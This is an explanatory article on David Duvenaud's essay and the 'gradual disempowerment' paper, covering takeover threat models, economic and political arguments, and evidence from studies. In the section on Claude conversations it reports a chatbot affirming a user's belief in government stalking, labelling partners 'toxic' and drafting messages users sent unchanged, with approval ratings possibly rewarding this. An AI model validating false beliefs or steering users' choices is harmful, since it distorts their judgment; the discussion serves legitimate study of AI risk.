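# David Duvenaud's Guardian essay on how AI could make humans irrelevant

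## What the essay says and where it came from

"Better at everything: how AI could make human beings irrelevant" is an essay by David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. The Guardian published it on 4 May 2025. Duvenaud warns that people could lose their say over how society runs simply because AI becomes the better choice for one role after another, even if machines never revolt.

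Duvenaud and five co-authors had already named this process "gradual disempowerment" in a January 2025 paper. The term means the loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people step by step, with no sudden takeover. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026) later introduced the phrase to a wide audience, and Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, credited the paper with coining it.

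This account of the essay follows *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, a short summary by the Schwartz Reisman Institute on the University of Toronto's website. The summary calls the essay an op-ed. The institute is not independent of Duvenaud, who is its co-director according to *David Duvenaud*, a profile by the AI safety nonprofit LawZero.

### The author and the paper

Duvenaud came to the subject from the technical side of AI safety. According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, he spent a sabbatical in 2023 and 2024 at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He led its Alignment Evaluations team and ran research on sabotage and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Alignment is how far a system does what people want. Duvenaud studied it in language models at Anthropic and now mostly studies it in states and institutions.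 In particular, he asks what would keep them serving people once machines match human abilities in all areas. MATS calls this "civilizational alignment".

In an interview recorded in August 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin that he was an amateur in sociology, history and economics. He said he hoped a naive first attempt would provoke specialists into making a better one.

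*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the essay's case at greater length and more carefully. It examines the economy, culture and the state, and how trouble in one could spread to the others. Jan Kulveit, of Charles University in Prague, wrote it with Duvenaud, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, David Krueger and Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus. Duvenaud says the thinking about culture is largely Kulveit's.

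In July 2025 the argument appeared again as a position paper in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) put their conclusion in the new title, "Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment". A position paper argues for a view and need not report an experiment, and this one analyzes how societies work. Its acceptance suggests that reviewers found the argument worth the field's attention, but it isn't evidence of how likely the outcome is.

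### How this differs from an AI takeover

Kulveit and colleagues say on the paper's website that two kinds of scenario have dominated discussion of catastrophic risk from AI. In one, people misuse the technology, for instance to mount cyberattacks or build new biological weapons. In the other, an AI system with its own goals deceives its makers for a while, then acts abruptly to gain a decisive advantage. Most safety work addresses these two scenarios. Researchers try to keep models honest and test them for dangerous capabilities, and policy specialists write rules based on the tests.

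Both scenarios have a culprit and a moment when things go wrong. Gradual disempowerment need have neither. Capabilities can rise in small steps, no AI has to plot with any other, and each replacement can look like the ordinary adoption of a better tool. The authors set out the reasoning as six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
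2. Two things keep them in line. One is explicit control: people deliberately steer institutions, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is implicit alignment, the pull towards serving people that institutions feel because they need human labour and cooperation.
3. As these systems come to rely less on human work and thought, both weaken.
4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
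5. The systems depend on each other, so a failure in one can worsen the rest. A company can turn economic power into influence over regulation, and then use the regulation to gain more economic power.
6. If the systems drift far enough, and drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. They might not even be able to keep themselves alive. The authors count this as an existential catastrophe.

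The argument depends most on the third claim, which is also the hardest to check. Historians can study how much past governments needed their subjects, but there has never been a modern society that needed no human labour. Kulveit and colleagues concede this difficulty when they write that implicit alignment is hard to recognise because nobody has experienced its absence.

The sixth claim describes absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure basic needs or affect decisions at all. In relative disempowerment, which is milder, people are well off but their share of economic, cultural or political influence shrinks. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that a long and fairly pleasant period of relative disempowerment might come first, with cheap goods and better services for nearly everyone. If he is right, rising living standards would be poor evidence that disempowerment had stopped.

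An AI that reliably follows instructions would remove the danger of a rogue system, but Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent the gradual scenario. A firm's managers may ask its AI to take over the work of the staff, and the AI may do exactly as they ask. Competitors then come under more pressure to do the same, even though every firm still controls its AI.

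In the interview, Duvenaud said he thinks the most likely future is one in which gradual disempowerment gets some way and then something faster happens, such as a coup or a failure of AI alignment. People who had already lost touch with the workings of the state would be badly placed to resist. He also said that research on the more familiar kind of loss of control remains badly underfunded. The gradual scenario is therefore best read as a second way humans could lose control, which the paper argues could happen even without a sudden event.

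### The story the essay tells

According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Duvenaud begins by saying that AI labs are racing to prevent rogue AI takeovers while a subtler and more immediate danger unfolds. He argues that AI is becoming a better worker, decision-maker, artist and companion than people are. He supports this with recent findings on AI writing, AI doctors and AI assistants, and asks what place people will have once AI does everything better than they do.

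Duvenaud then turns to work, where businesses may find it hard to justify hiring a person they see as worse than the AI alternative. He predicts that readers will hear of friends who lose their jobs and struggle to find new ones, and that companies will freeze hiring "in anticipation of next year's better AI workers". Those who keep their jobs will spend more and more of the day accepting suggestions from "reliable, charming and eager-to-please AI assistants".

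A company that expects a much better AI worker next year has a reason to freeze hiring now, even if today's AI can't do the job. The first people affected may therefore be job seekers, with no layoffs to count or protest against.

The shrinking job is closer to the paper's main concern. An employee who spends the day approving an assistant's suggestions still has a salary and a title, and formally still makes the decisions. If the suggestions are nearly always good, checking them closely is a waste of time, and after a few years the employee may no longer be able to check them. An assistant that is pleasant and usually right can therefore reduce the employee's influence without reducing their income, and employment statistics would not show the change.

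The institute's summary then moves quickly to the larger stakes, which are people's agency, their institutions and their place in shaping the world. It does not explain how a society gets from passive office workers to citizens whom governments can ignore. Kulveit and colleagues offer an explanation, arguing that employers and states have treated people well largely because they needed them.

### Four remedies, and the authors' doubts

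Duvenaud proposes four steps, all of which draw on the paper: track AI's influence, oversee and regulate it, strengthen people's ability to organise and speak up for themselves, and learn how to steer civilisation.

For tracking, Kulveit and colleagues propose a set of indicators that follow AI's share in economic output, corporate decisions, culture and lawmaking, so that people notice the shift while they can still respond. But AI's share can grow without people losing influence. If a legislator uses AI to draft exactly the law that constituents asked for, the count of AI-drafted bills goes up even though the legislator has given up no influence. Duvenaud raised a version of this problem in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said that to measure disempowerment, researchers must define what it means for a group to want something and then work out what would have happened otherwise. Turan and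 others were by then trying to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud called the task very hard and some of the most basic groundwork the subject needs.

The paper's most concrete proposals are for oversight and regulation: rules that require human oversight, limits on how autonomously AI may act, and taxes on the revenue it generates. The paper calls most such measures "stopgaps". By its own argument, a country or company that keeps people involved is slower and has higher costs, and those who resist the pressure to automate eventually lose out to those who do not. Human oversight can also become hollow, as the essay's office worker illustrates.

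Three months after the essay appeared, Duvenaud told Wiblin that politicians will promise to keep humans in the loop, but that competition will leave governments unable to deliver, however often voters ask. This is in tension with the essay, which recommends oversight. The most likely explanation is timing. He also said that institutions must improve before people lose their power in practice, so oversight rules may work early on but fail later.

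Taxes on AI revenue could pay for a decent income for people whose work has lost its value. But Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. These taxes would therefore help create such a state, unless citizens had secured their political power by other means.

The essay's call to help people organise concerns those other means, and it matches the paper's call to protect human influence. In the paper's terms, organising strengthens explicit control but cannot restore implicit alignment, because workers gain no leverage from withholding labour that nobody needs. They would be left with the vote, the courts and public pressure, and would have to rely on these more than people do now. The authors worry that AI could weaken these too, by giving states unprecedented influence over culture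 and behaviour and so making it harder for people to act together.

Learning to steer civilisation is the vaguest of the four. The closest the paper comes to it is a call for research into how very large numbers of interacting people, institutions and AI systems behave. Duvenaud has since made one part of it more concrete. He and a few others, including Alec Radford, one of the creators of the GPT models, were training language models only on text written before a cut-off such as 1930. The researchers can then check how much probability a model assigns to a real headline from 1940. They adjust the prompts and software around the model until its forecasts of the known past improve, then use the same set-up to ask a model trained on text up to 2025 about 2035.

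The team hopes to forecast the effects of policy choices, in the form "if governments adopt this policy, that will follow". A politician could point to such a forecast when asking voters to accept a burdensome agreement. But later knowledge gets into the old texts, so the team has to look for signs of it, such as a mention of genetic engineering in a document supposedly from the 1930s. Duvenaud also agreed that the future will be harder to predict than the past, because events are speeding up. At the time of the interview, the project was far from being able to guide decisions; the models were small and he was asking for volunteers.

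The authors acknowledge in their summary that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment".

### What the essay keeps and what it drops

According to the institute's summary, Duvenaud's essay keeps the paper's contrast with a rogue takeover and describes machines displacing people in the same roles that Kulveit and colleagues list: economic labour, decision-making, artistic creation and companionship.

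The summary omits why institutions serve people in the first place, how economic, cultural and political losses reinforce one another, and the taxes on AI revenue. It also omits the paper's warning that disempowerment could plausibly lead to human extinction, and it replaces the admission that nobody has a plan with the assurance that the outcome "isn't inevitable". Both statements can be true, but they give readers quite different ideas of how hard the problem is.

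The most important omission is the explanation of why institutions serve people. Without it, the story looks like a forecast of unemployment, and people commonly answer such forecasts by saying that new kinds of work will appear or that the state can pay everyone an income. Neither answer refutes the paper's argument. Someone who lives comfortably on a state income, but whose work and cooperation nobody needs, has lost the bargaining power that ordinary people have relied on and must trust whoever controls the payments to keep making them.

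## Why people who are no longer needed could lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to explain implicit alignment. People in rich countries can count on being able to buy it, even though nobody is in charge of getting it to them and nobody has to campaign for it. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas act mostly out of self-interest, and their customers can pay mainly because they do useful work themselves.

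Explicit control also depends on people being needed. A strike loses its force when nobody needs the work, and a boycott only hurts a company that needs those customers' money. A ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, but somebody has to carry out the result of an election. So far that has meant officials, police officers and soldiers, who could refuse to serve a government that ignored the result.

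Being needed has never guaranteed good treatment. Slaveholders needed the people they enslaved. British factories couldn't run without workers, yet Allen (2009) found that real wages stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew. Duvenaud's argument allows for such cases. He told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best recipe for growth. If so, people did well when their work was worth more free than forced. Elsewhere, their usefulness secured them only a minimum, which can be very low. Duvenaud said that even North Korea's government has to feed its farmers and soldiers, but famine killed hundreds of thousands of North Koreans in the 1990s.

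Pensioners are harder for the theory to explain, because few employers need them, yet many democracies support them well. But they can vote, and most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Pensioners' position may rest partly on other people's work, so it can't show what would happen if nobody's work mattered.

### The economy

The labour share in the United States (the part of national income paid to people for their work) has stayed at about 60% for over a century, according to data Kulveit and colleagues retrieved in December 2024. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP. People therefore do most of the producing and buying.

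Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. People still decide which sums a calculator should do. The authors argue that AI can increasingly make such decisions as well as carry out the work, which would leave people fewer kinds of work to move to. Firms would hand over work, and then decisions such as which suppliers to use, because their rivals do. Training a human expert takes years, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing and pays no minimum wage or social security contributions for it.

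People's skills may decline before AI can do their jobs. A student who expects AI to do a job within five years has little reason to spend five years training for it, and an employer has little reason to pay for the training. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary. This can happen even if the forecast is wrong, as long as enough people act on it.

In an invented example, an economy grows tenfold while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 6%, and prices and population stay the same. Total pay would not change, but people could still lose influence because they would earn a much smaller share of the economy's income.

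| Illustration | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | 100 | 1,000 |
| Labour share | 60% | 6% |
| Pay | 60 | 60 |
| All other income | 40 | 940 |

In relative disempowerment, workers can buy exactly what they could before, but their share of total income falls to a tenth of what it was. Businesses that once depended on selling to workers can now do better by supplying data centres or whoever receives the rest of the income.

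Disempowerment becomes absolute if basic goods become too expensive. Say workers earn 60 and spend half of it on food, housing and energy. If AI companies want the same land and electricity and bid prices up sixfold, those basics will cost 180, three times what workers earn, and cheap entertainment wouldn't make up for that. Duvenaud expects this kind of competition to come late, once the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or power runs short. Rising pay in the meantime wouldn't rule it out. In a simple model in the paper, wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

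### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and values as variants that compete to spread, much as genes do. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as a good recipe or a common currency does. Others exploit human weaknesses, like parasites. Until now both kinds have needed people to keep and spread them, which limited the damage the harmful ones could do. A community that adopted a sufficiently destructive idea tended to lose out to its neighbours, and the idea died out too.

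Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as believing in no violence and no sex. A crusade crushed them, which is better evidence that their enemies were strong than that their beliefs harmed believers. Competition between groups is a rough filter because it favours cultures that survive, and these overlap only partly with cultures that are good to live in.

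AI could remove even this limit, because machines can write, select and pass on ideas themselves. An ideology that drove away or harmed its human followers could survive without them. AI could also generate and test ideas far faster than people do, leaving societies less time to learn which ones to distrust.

The authors find an early and fairly harmless example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' systems. However, much of this spread happened because people found Sydney fascinating. The case shows that machines can help preserve a cultural pattern, but not yet that a pattern can thrive without human interest.

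Under relative disempowerment, human culture could thrive but have little influence. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever but remain marginal in the countries around them. Under absolute disempowerment, machines would mostly make culture for each other, and people could neither follow it nor benefit from it.

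People might also fail to notice the change. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that cultural loss is hard to notice because it changes what people want, whereas people know when they have lost a job. That would explain why people might not resist. It also makes the claim hard to test, since people's contentment could mean either that nothing is wrong or that their values have already shifted. Of the paper's three accounts, the cultural one is the least constrained by evidence.

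### The state

States have needed workers to pay taxes on their wages, recruits to serve as soldiers and police, and most citizens to obey the law without constant policing.

Governments could come to depend much less on workers' taxes if labour's share of GDP fell. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues for a tax on AI use, drawing on a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood. The most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP, is *s* / (1 + *εs*), where *s* is the labour share and *ε* reflects how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. With an assumed *ε* of 0.5, the ceiling is about 46% of GDP when the labour share is 60%, and just under 6% in an illustrative case where the labour share is 6%. In that case, a government would have to find most of its money elsewhere, and would lose less revenue if its citizens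 were badly educated or unhealthy.

Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security services. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Automated forces would remove that check, and AI surveillance might let a government break up a protest before it grew.

Duvenaud supports the link between need and rights with a story he attributes to the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In the 1700s, armies of musketeers began to beat knights backed by poorly armed peasants, so Prussia had to educate its population to field such an army, although its elites resisted. If military competition helped to create modern states that invest in their citizens, he reasons, it could also undo them. But Prussia schooled its subjects long before it let them choose a government, so the case supports the idea that states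 provide what they need people to have, but is weaker evidence that they also give people power.

The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes on its citizens' work. According to the paper, citizens who pay little tax are less involved in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of the elites and the military. Duvenaud's example is Saudi Arabia, where well-connected families hold comfortable make-work jobs that they can lose by causing trouble. He contrasts it with Norway, where a strong democratic government committed to sharing the oil wealth.

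Norway shows that oil income doesn't have to make a state unresponsive. Norwegians had a working democracy before they found oil, which suggests that the order matters, and many countries would also have one before AI replaced their workers. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so their government never stopped needing them. Saudi Arabia also still needs people to staff its army and ministries. No oil state has become as independent of its people as a fully automated state could be. The comparison makes it plausible that a state becomes less responsive when it needs its people less, but two countries with very different histories can't show how strong the effect is or how long good institutions would resist it.

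### How a loss in one area spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between these systems can also do harm. People usually expect the systems to correct each other, with governments regulating companies and public opinion restraining governments. But the tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and attitudes to smoking. Today, the authors point out, companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI own most of the largest social media sites.

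Fixing one system can also put more strain on another. In the illustration, a 10% tax on the 940 of other income would raise 94, so the state could replace every worker's wage and have money left over. But people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them, just when it had its own reasons to replace officials and soldiers with AI.

Duvenaud thinks this dependence would change politics too. If people live on a basic income from a budget they can't enlarge by working, each group gains by persuading the government to favour it over the others, whereas people who earn their own living can succeed without making anyone else poorer. He told 80,000 Hours that many citizens could become "full-time activists", and that governments would find so much unrest intolerable and restrict citizens' freedom to organise. The host, Rob Wiblin, doubted that competition between countries would be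 fierce enough to force a government to do this. The competition for shares seems more likely than the crackdown, which also requires a government that is willing and able to carry it out.

The authors argue that the connections between systems have no built-in bias towards human interests. If so, they have no built-in bias against those interests either, and a responsive government could break up a company that had grown too powerful, or a cultural backlash could make some uses of AI unprofitable. Losses would reinforce each other most dangerously if all three systems weakened together, which the authors expect because companies, governments and individuals would all have their own reasons to choose AI.

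### Would people still find work?

Many economists would object to the first step of this argument. By the principle of comparative advantage, people can gain by trading with someone who is better at everything, as long as they concentrate on the work where their disadvantage is smallest. Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or 20 translations in an hour, and a person can produce one of either. The AI gives up five designs for each translation it makes, while the person gives up only one. Both gain if the person translates and sells each translation to the AI for between one and five designs.

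Duvenaud accepts the principle but replies that hiring people has costs of its own, and that employers will come to see human workers as unreliable. Few businesses would want to employ 12-year-olds at a dollar an hour even if it were legal, and letting a human surgeon operate may one day look just as irresponsible.

This reply works where supervising a person costs more than the person's work is worth. It works less well for jobs in which customers want a human, such as looking after small children or leading worship. The objection's more basic weakness is that people could still earn some wage without earning enough to live on. If an hour of AI time costs ten cents and yields 20 translations, nobody will pay a person more than half a cent for one. Wiblin similarly said that machines might eventually do everything for less than it costs to feed a human. He also thought economists had good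 reasons to expect mass unemployment to take quite a while, and Duvenaud's reply doesn't show otherwise.

But people could lose influence even if they kept their jobs. In the illustration, everyone could still have a job at the same pay as before, while workers' share of the economy fell from 60% to 6%.

### Would owning the AI be enough?

The other economic objection is that AI's profits have to go to someone. If people own the AI systems, they receive those profits and end up richer and perhaps more powerful than ever.

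Duvenaud responds with the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet most of the new wealth went to others. The paper takes the comparison from Millidge (2024), who gives several reasons in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* why owners fall behind when an economy changes quickly. The most valuable assets are new ones, such as factories in the Industrial Revolution and perhaps computing power or AI systems in the future. Investors can't easily buy a share of every young company. Managers also know far more about a business than its shareholders do, so shareholders can lose control of a business while they still own it.

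Millidge also calculates how quickly existing owners' share of wealth could shrink. If they capture 99% of the value in each round of growth and newcomers take 1%, their share after *n* rounds is 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls to half after about 69 rounds. If they capture only half, which he considers closer to what has happened in the past, their share is below a tenth after four rounds. The calculation treats each round as if new wealth far exceeded the old, so it overstates how fast the share falls when growth is slow. The effect on humans' total share also depends on who the newcomers are, because value that goes to a human entrepreneur stays in human hands.

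The history is less dramatic than Duvenaud's version, in which, as far as he understood, the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2008) cites figures showing that rents per acre tripled between 1790 and 1878, then fell by 27% by 1910, to about twice their starting level. Aristocrats' wealth grew during the boom, but more slowly than that of the new industrialists. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) used records of the estates that hereditary peers left at death, and found that the peers' economic decline began only after the First World War.

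Rothery (2007), in *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870-1935*, found that gentry in three counties kept up their overall wealth through an agricultural depression by moving money out of land and into safer investments. According to Doepke and Zilibotti, many aristocrats had instead put little into industry and borrowed against their estates to pay for their way of life, while legal restrictions kept many from selling land. People who own AI shares could avoid those mistakes, which weakens the comparison. But Doepke and Zilibotti also argue that living on rents gave families little reason to teach their children patience or hard work, and that the same happened to the industrialists' own descendants. It might also happen to a whole population living on AI profits.

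Britain's aristocrats stayed comfortable for generations while their political power weakened. Landowners dominated Parliament for most of the nineteenth century, according to a history textbook published by Macmillan. By the second half of the twentieth century, according to *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*, an article in the London Review of Books, the old landed establishment monopolised little beyond the royal court, a few elite regiments and, to a shrinking extent, the Foreign Office and some colonial governorships. This history fits relative disempowerment well but gives little support to absolute disempowerment.

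The people who displaced them were also human. For humanity as a whole to lose out in the same way, AI systems would have to own property or control it in practice. Duvenaud thinks that permanently denying legal personhood to society's most productive beings would be unstable. Millidge thinks that AI managers could hold the real power even if people remained the legal owners. A commenter on Millidge's post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, objected that managers truly loyal to their owners would prevent this. Whether ownership protects people therefore depends partly on how well alignment works.

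Share ownership also depends on the state, because shares are worth only what courts and police will enforce. Duvenaud admitted to 80,000 Hours that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting a small part of AI's profits forever, and called this one of the fuzzier parts of the argument. His reply shows that owning an economy's assets doesn't guarantee control over it, but not that the owners would end up poor.

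The objection is much weaker for people who own very little. Today someone who loses everything can usually start again by working. Duvenaud warned that if people can no longer earn a living through work, it is hard to see how someone who lost their capital would ever recover.

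## What studies and events show so far

Nobody has yet measured how much influence people have lost to AI. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out that Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario without giving a probability or timetable. The available evidence concerns separate steps in their argument, such as whether AI can match people's work and what happens to people who come to rely on it.

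### Poems and prose

According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Duvenaud's essay draws on recent studies in which AI-generated content was indistinguishable from human work. The institute doesn't name the studies in its summary, but Kulveit and colleagues cite one that fits the description, a pair of poetry experiments by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery from November 2024.

Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* describes two experiments. In the first, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by a well-known poet and five by ChatGPT-3.5 in that poet's style. They guessed the author correctly about 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In the second, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities. Readers who didn't know who had written the poems rated the AI ones higher on average. Readers who believed a poem came from AI rated it lower, whoever had written it.

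Davis (2024) objected in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* that the AI and human poems are easy to tell apart. He found that a simple rule about rhyme and stanza form sorts about 88% of them correctly. About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less, and they probably had the wrong idea of what AI poems look like. The result therefore reflects casual readers' expectations as much as the quality of the verse.

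Models newer than ChatGPT-3.5 have produced similar results. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025), 126 Czech speakers read stanzas by human poets and by GPT-4.5. They correctly identified the author as human or AI 45.8% of the time, and they too gave lower ratings to poems they thought were by AI.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) used more demanding judges. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative-writing programmes, to imitate acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. Three AI models did the same, and the writers judged pairs of passages without knowing who had written which. When the models worked only from a prompt, the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases. When the models had been further trained on each author's complete works, the writers preferred the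 AI passage in 62% of cases. Many said afterwards that they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

The study's 131 lay judges preferred the AI passages in both conditions, but such preferences may be weak. In a similar comparison, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 516 general readers hardly agreed with one another about quality. Their agreement score was 0.08, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement.

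These experiments make it plausible that a publisher could replace some writers without readers noticing. They can't show who would then decide what gets written, or whose ideas would spread. Readers' lower ratings for supposed AI work suggest that many people value human authorship for its own sake. That preference can protect human writers only if readers know whether a person wrote what they are buying, and a publisher who saves money with AI has a reason not to tell them. Several of the writers wanted publishers and online platforms to require disclosure.

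### Medical advice

The institute's summary also mentions AI doctors who receive higher ratings for bedside manner. A 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues used that phrase, although it is unclear from the summary whether Duvenaud had the study in mind. The researchers took 195 patient questions that doctors had answered for free on a Reddit forum and had ChatGPT answer them too. Three clinicians then rated "the empathy or bedside manner provided" and found 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

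Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies of this type. AI scored higher in 13 of them, and its average lead was about two points on a ten-point scale. But the raters judged only written text, not a doctor's voice or manner in person, and most were not the patients who needed the advice.

In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) tested whether patients would feel the same about an answer if they knew that a machine wrote it. Each of 1,454 Americans read one question from the Ayers study and one answer, sometimes labelled with the wrong author. The participants imagined that they were the patient and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5.

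| Real author | Rating if participants believed a physician wrote it | Rating if participants believed a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Like the poetry readers, people rated an answer lower when they thought it came from a chatbot. But chatbot answers identified as such still scored higher than doctors' answers attributed to doctors, 3.30 to 2.58. At least in writing, people's preference for human care may not be strong enough to keep them from choosing a chatbot.

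The doctors' answers also seemed far more hurried. A doctor with ten more minutes might have matched the chatbot, but a health service would have to pay for that time, while a longer chatbot answer costs almost nothing. Kulveit and colleagues expect cost differences like this to lead to AI replacing people.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* reports that when health professionals asked difficult questions about drug treatment, ChatGPT's answers contained factual errors three to eight times as often as physicians' answers. A more recent system, Google's AMIE, did better with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed 100 people before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Assessors who didn't know whether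 AMIE or a clinician had produced the diagnoses and treatment plans rated the two about equally good overall, although the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients ended up healthier. It also didn't replace anyone, since a physician watched every chat live, ready to step in, and a clinician then saw the patient and made the decisions. It would matter more for Duvenaud's thesis if clinics later decided that the watching physician was an unnecessary expense.

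### Paid freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on whole freelance projects rather than short passages or single answers. It uses 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Most were real jobs that professionals had already completed. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer did, and human evaluators compare the two results. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

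In October 2025 the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects it was tested on, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that AI was far from being able to do most economically valuable remote work. That conclusion held for about a year. In November 2026 Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had completed 41.3%, about twice as many as its own Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

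This rise is the strongest evidence so far for the premise that AI can take over skilled work. But the index measures whether AI could replace a person on a project, and people can be replaceable without having lost influence. If an agent can now do a $200 design job well, the score is the same whether the client uses it instead of hiring a freelancer or the freelancer uses it to finish in an hour and keeps the fee.

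The projects also cover only 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote jobs, and clients may continue to need people longest for the excluded work.

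### Conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment in the way people already use AI. The study is not an independent check on the thesis. Two of its four authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also wrote the thesis paper, and the other two were at Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude was the source of the data.

It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured whether a conversation could have such an effect. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that government agents were stalking them. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages that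 the user apparently sent word for word.

The researchers had Claude models sort 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 by severity. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases involving value judgments or actions were rarer, but each type occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

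Evidence of actual harm was scarcer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, in some cases by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had followed Claude's advice or sent messages it wrote, then showed signs of regret. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. Classification errors could also make the measured rates too high or too low. The model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but these cases are so rare that even a few errors could noticeably change the rates.

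Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. If companies train their models to earn approval, they may reward the behaviour that worries the researchers. Among the conversations that users chose to rate, those with this potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and a change in who sends ratings could explain it.

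Sharma and colleagues link their work to gradual disempowerment through teams of people and AI. They reason that people will have to compete with other people who use AI before they have to compete with independent AI systems. If those teams are faster and win, but their work no longer reflects the values of the people in them, important work would drift away from human values while people were still nominally doing it.

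The study doesn't test whether gradual disempowerment is happening, and describes it as more permanent and structural than anything it measured. The gap is wide, because under the study's definition even a prisoner can be empowered if they understand their situation and act on their own values, and so can a citizen whose government ignores everyone. The low rates are good news about Claude's users but weak evidence against Duvenaud's thesis.

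### Supervision at work

Evidence from companies gives some support to Duvenaud's prediction that office workers will spend more and more of the day accepting an AI assistant's suggestions. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports what an MIT working group found at more than 20 companies, mainly large employers in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. The researchers interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan. Where companies used generative AI, people moved from doing a task to supervising it. Some customer service staff, for example, now oversee a customer's exchange with a bot instead of talking to the customer themselves.

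Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect of AI on the skills jobs require. Some uses of AI were meant to make a task easier for beginners, while others needed as much expertise as before or more. Jobs supervising machines also vary in quality. Operators in nuclear power have interesting and well-paid work, whereas people who mind automated equipment in factories often earn less. Armstrong and Shah conclude that the outcome depends largely on employers' choices.

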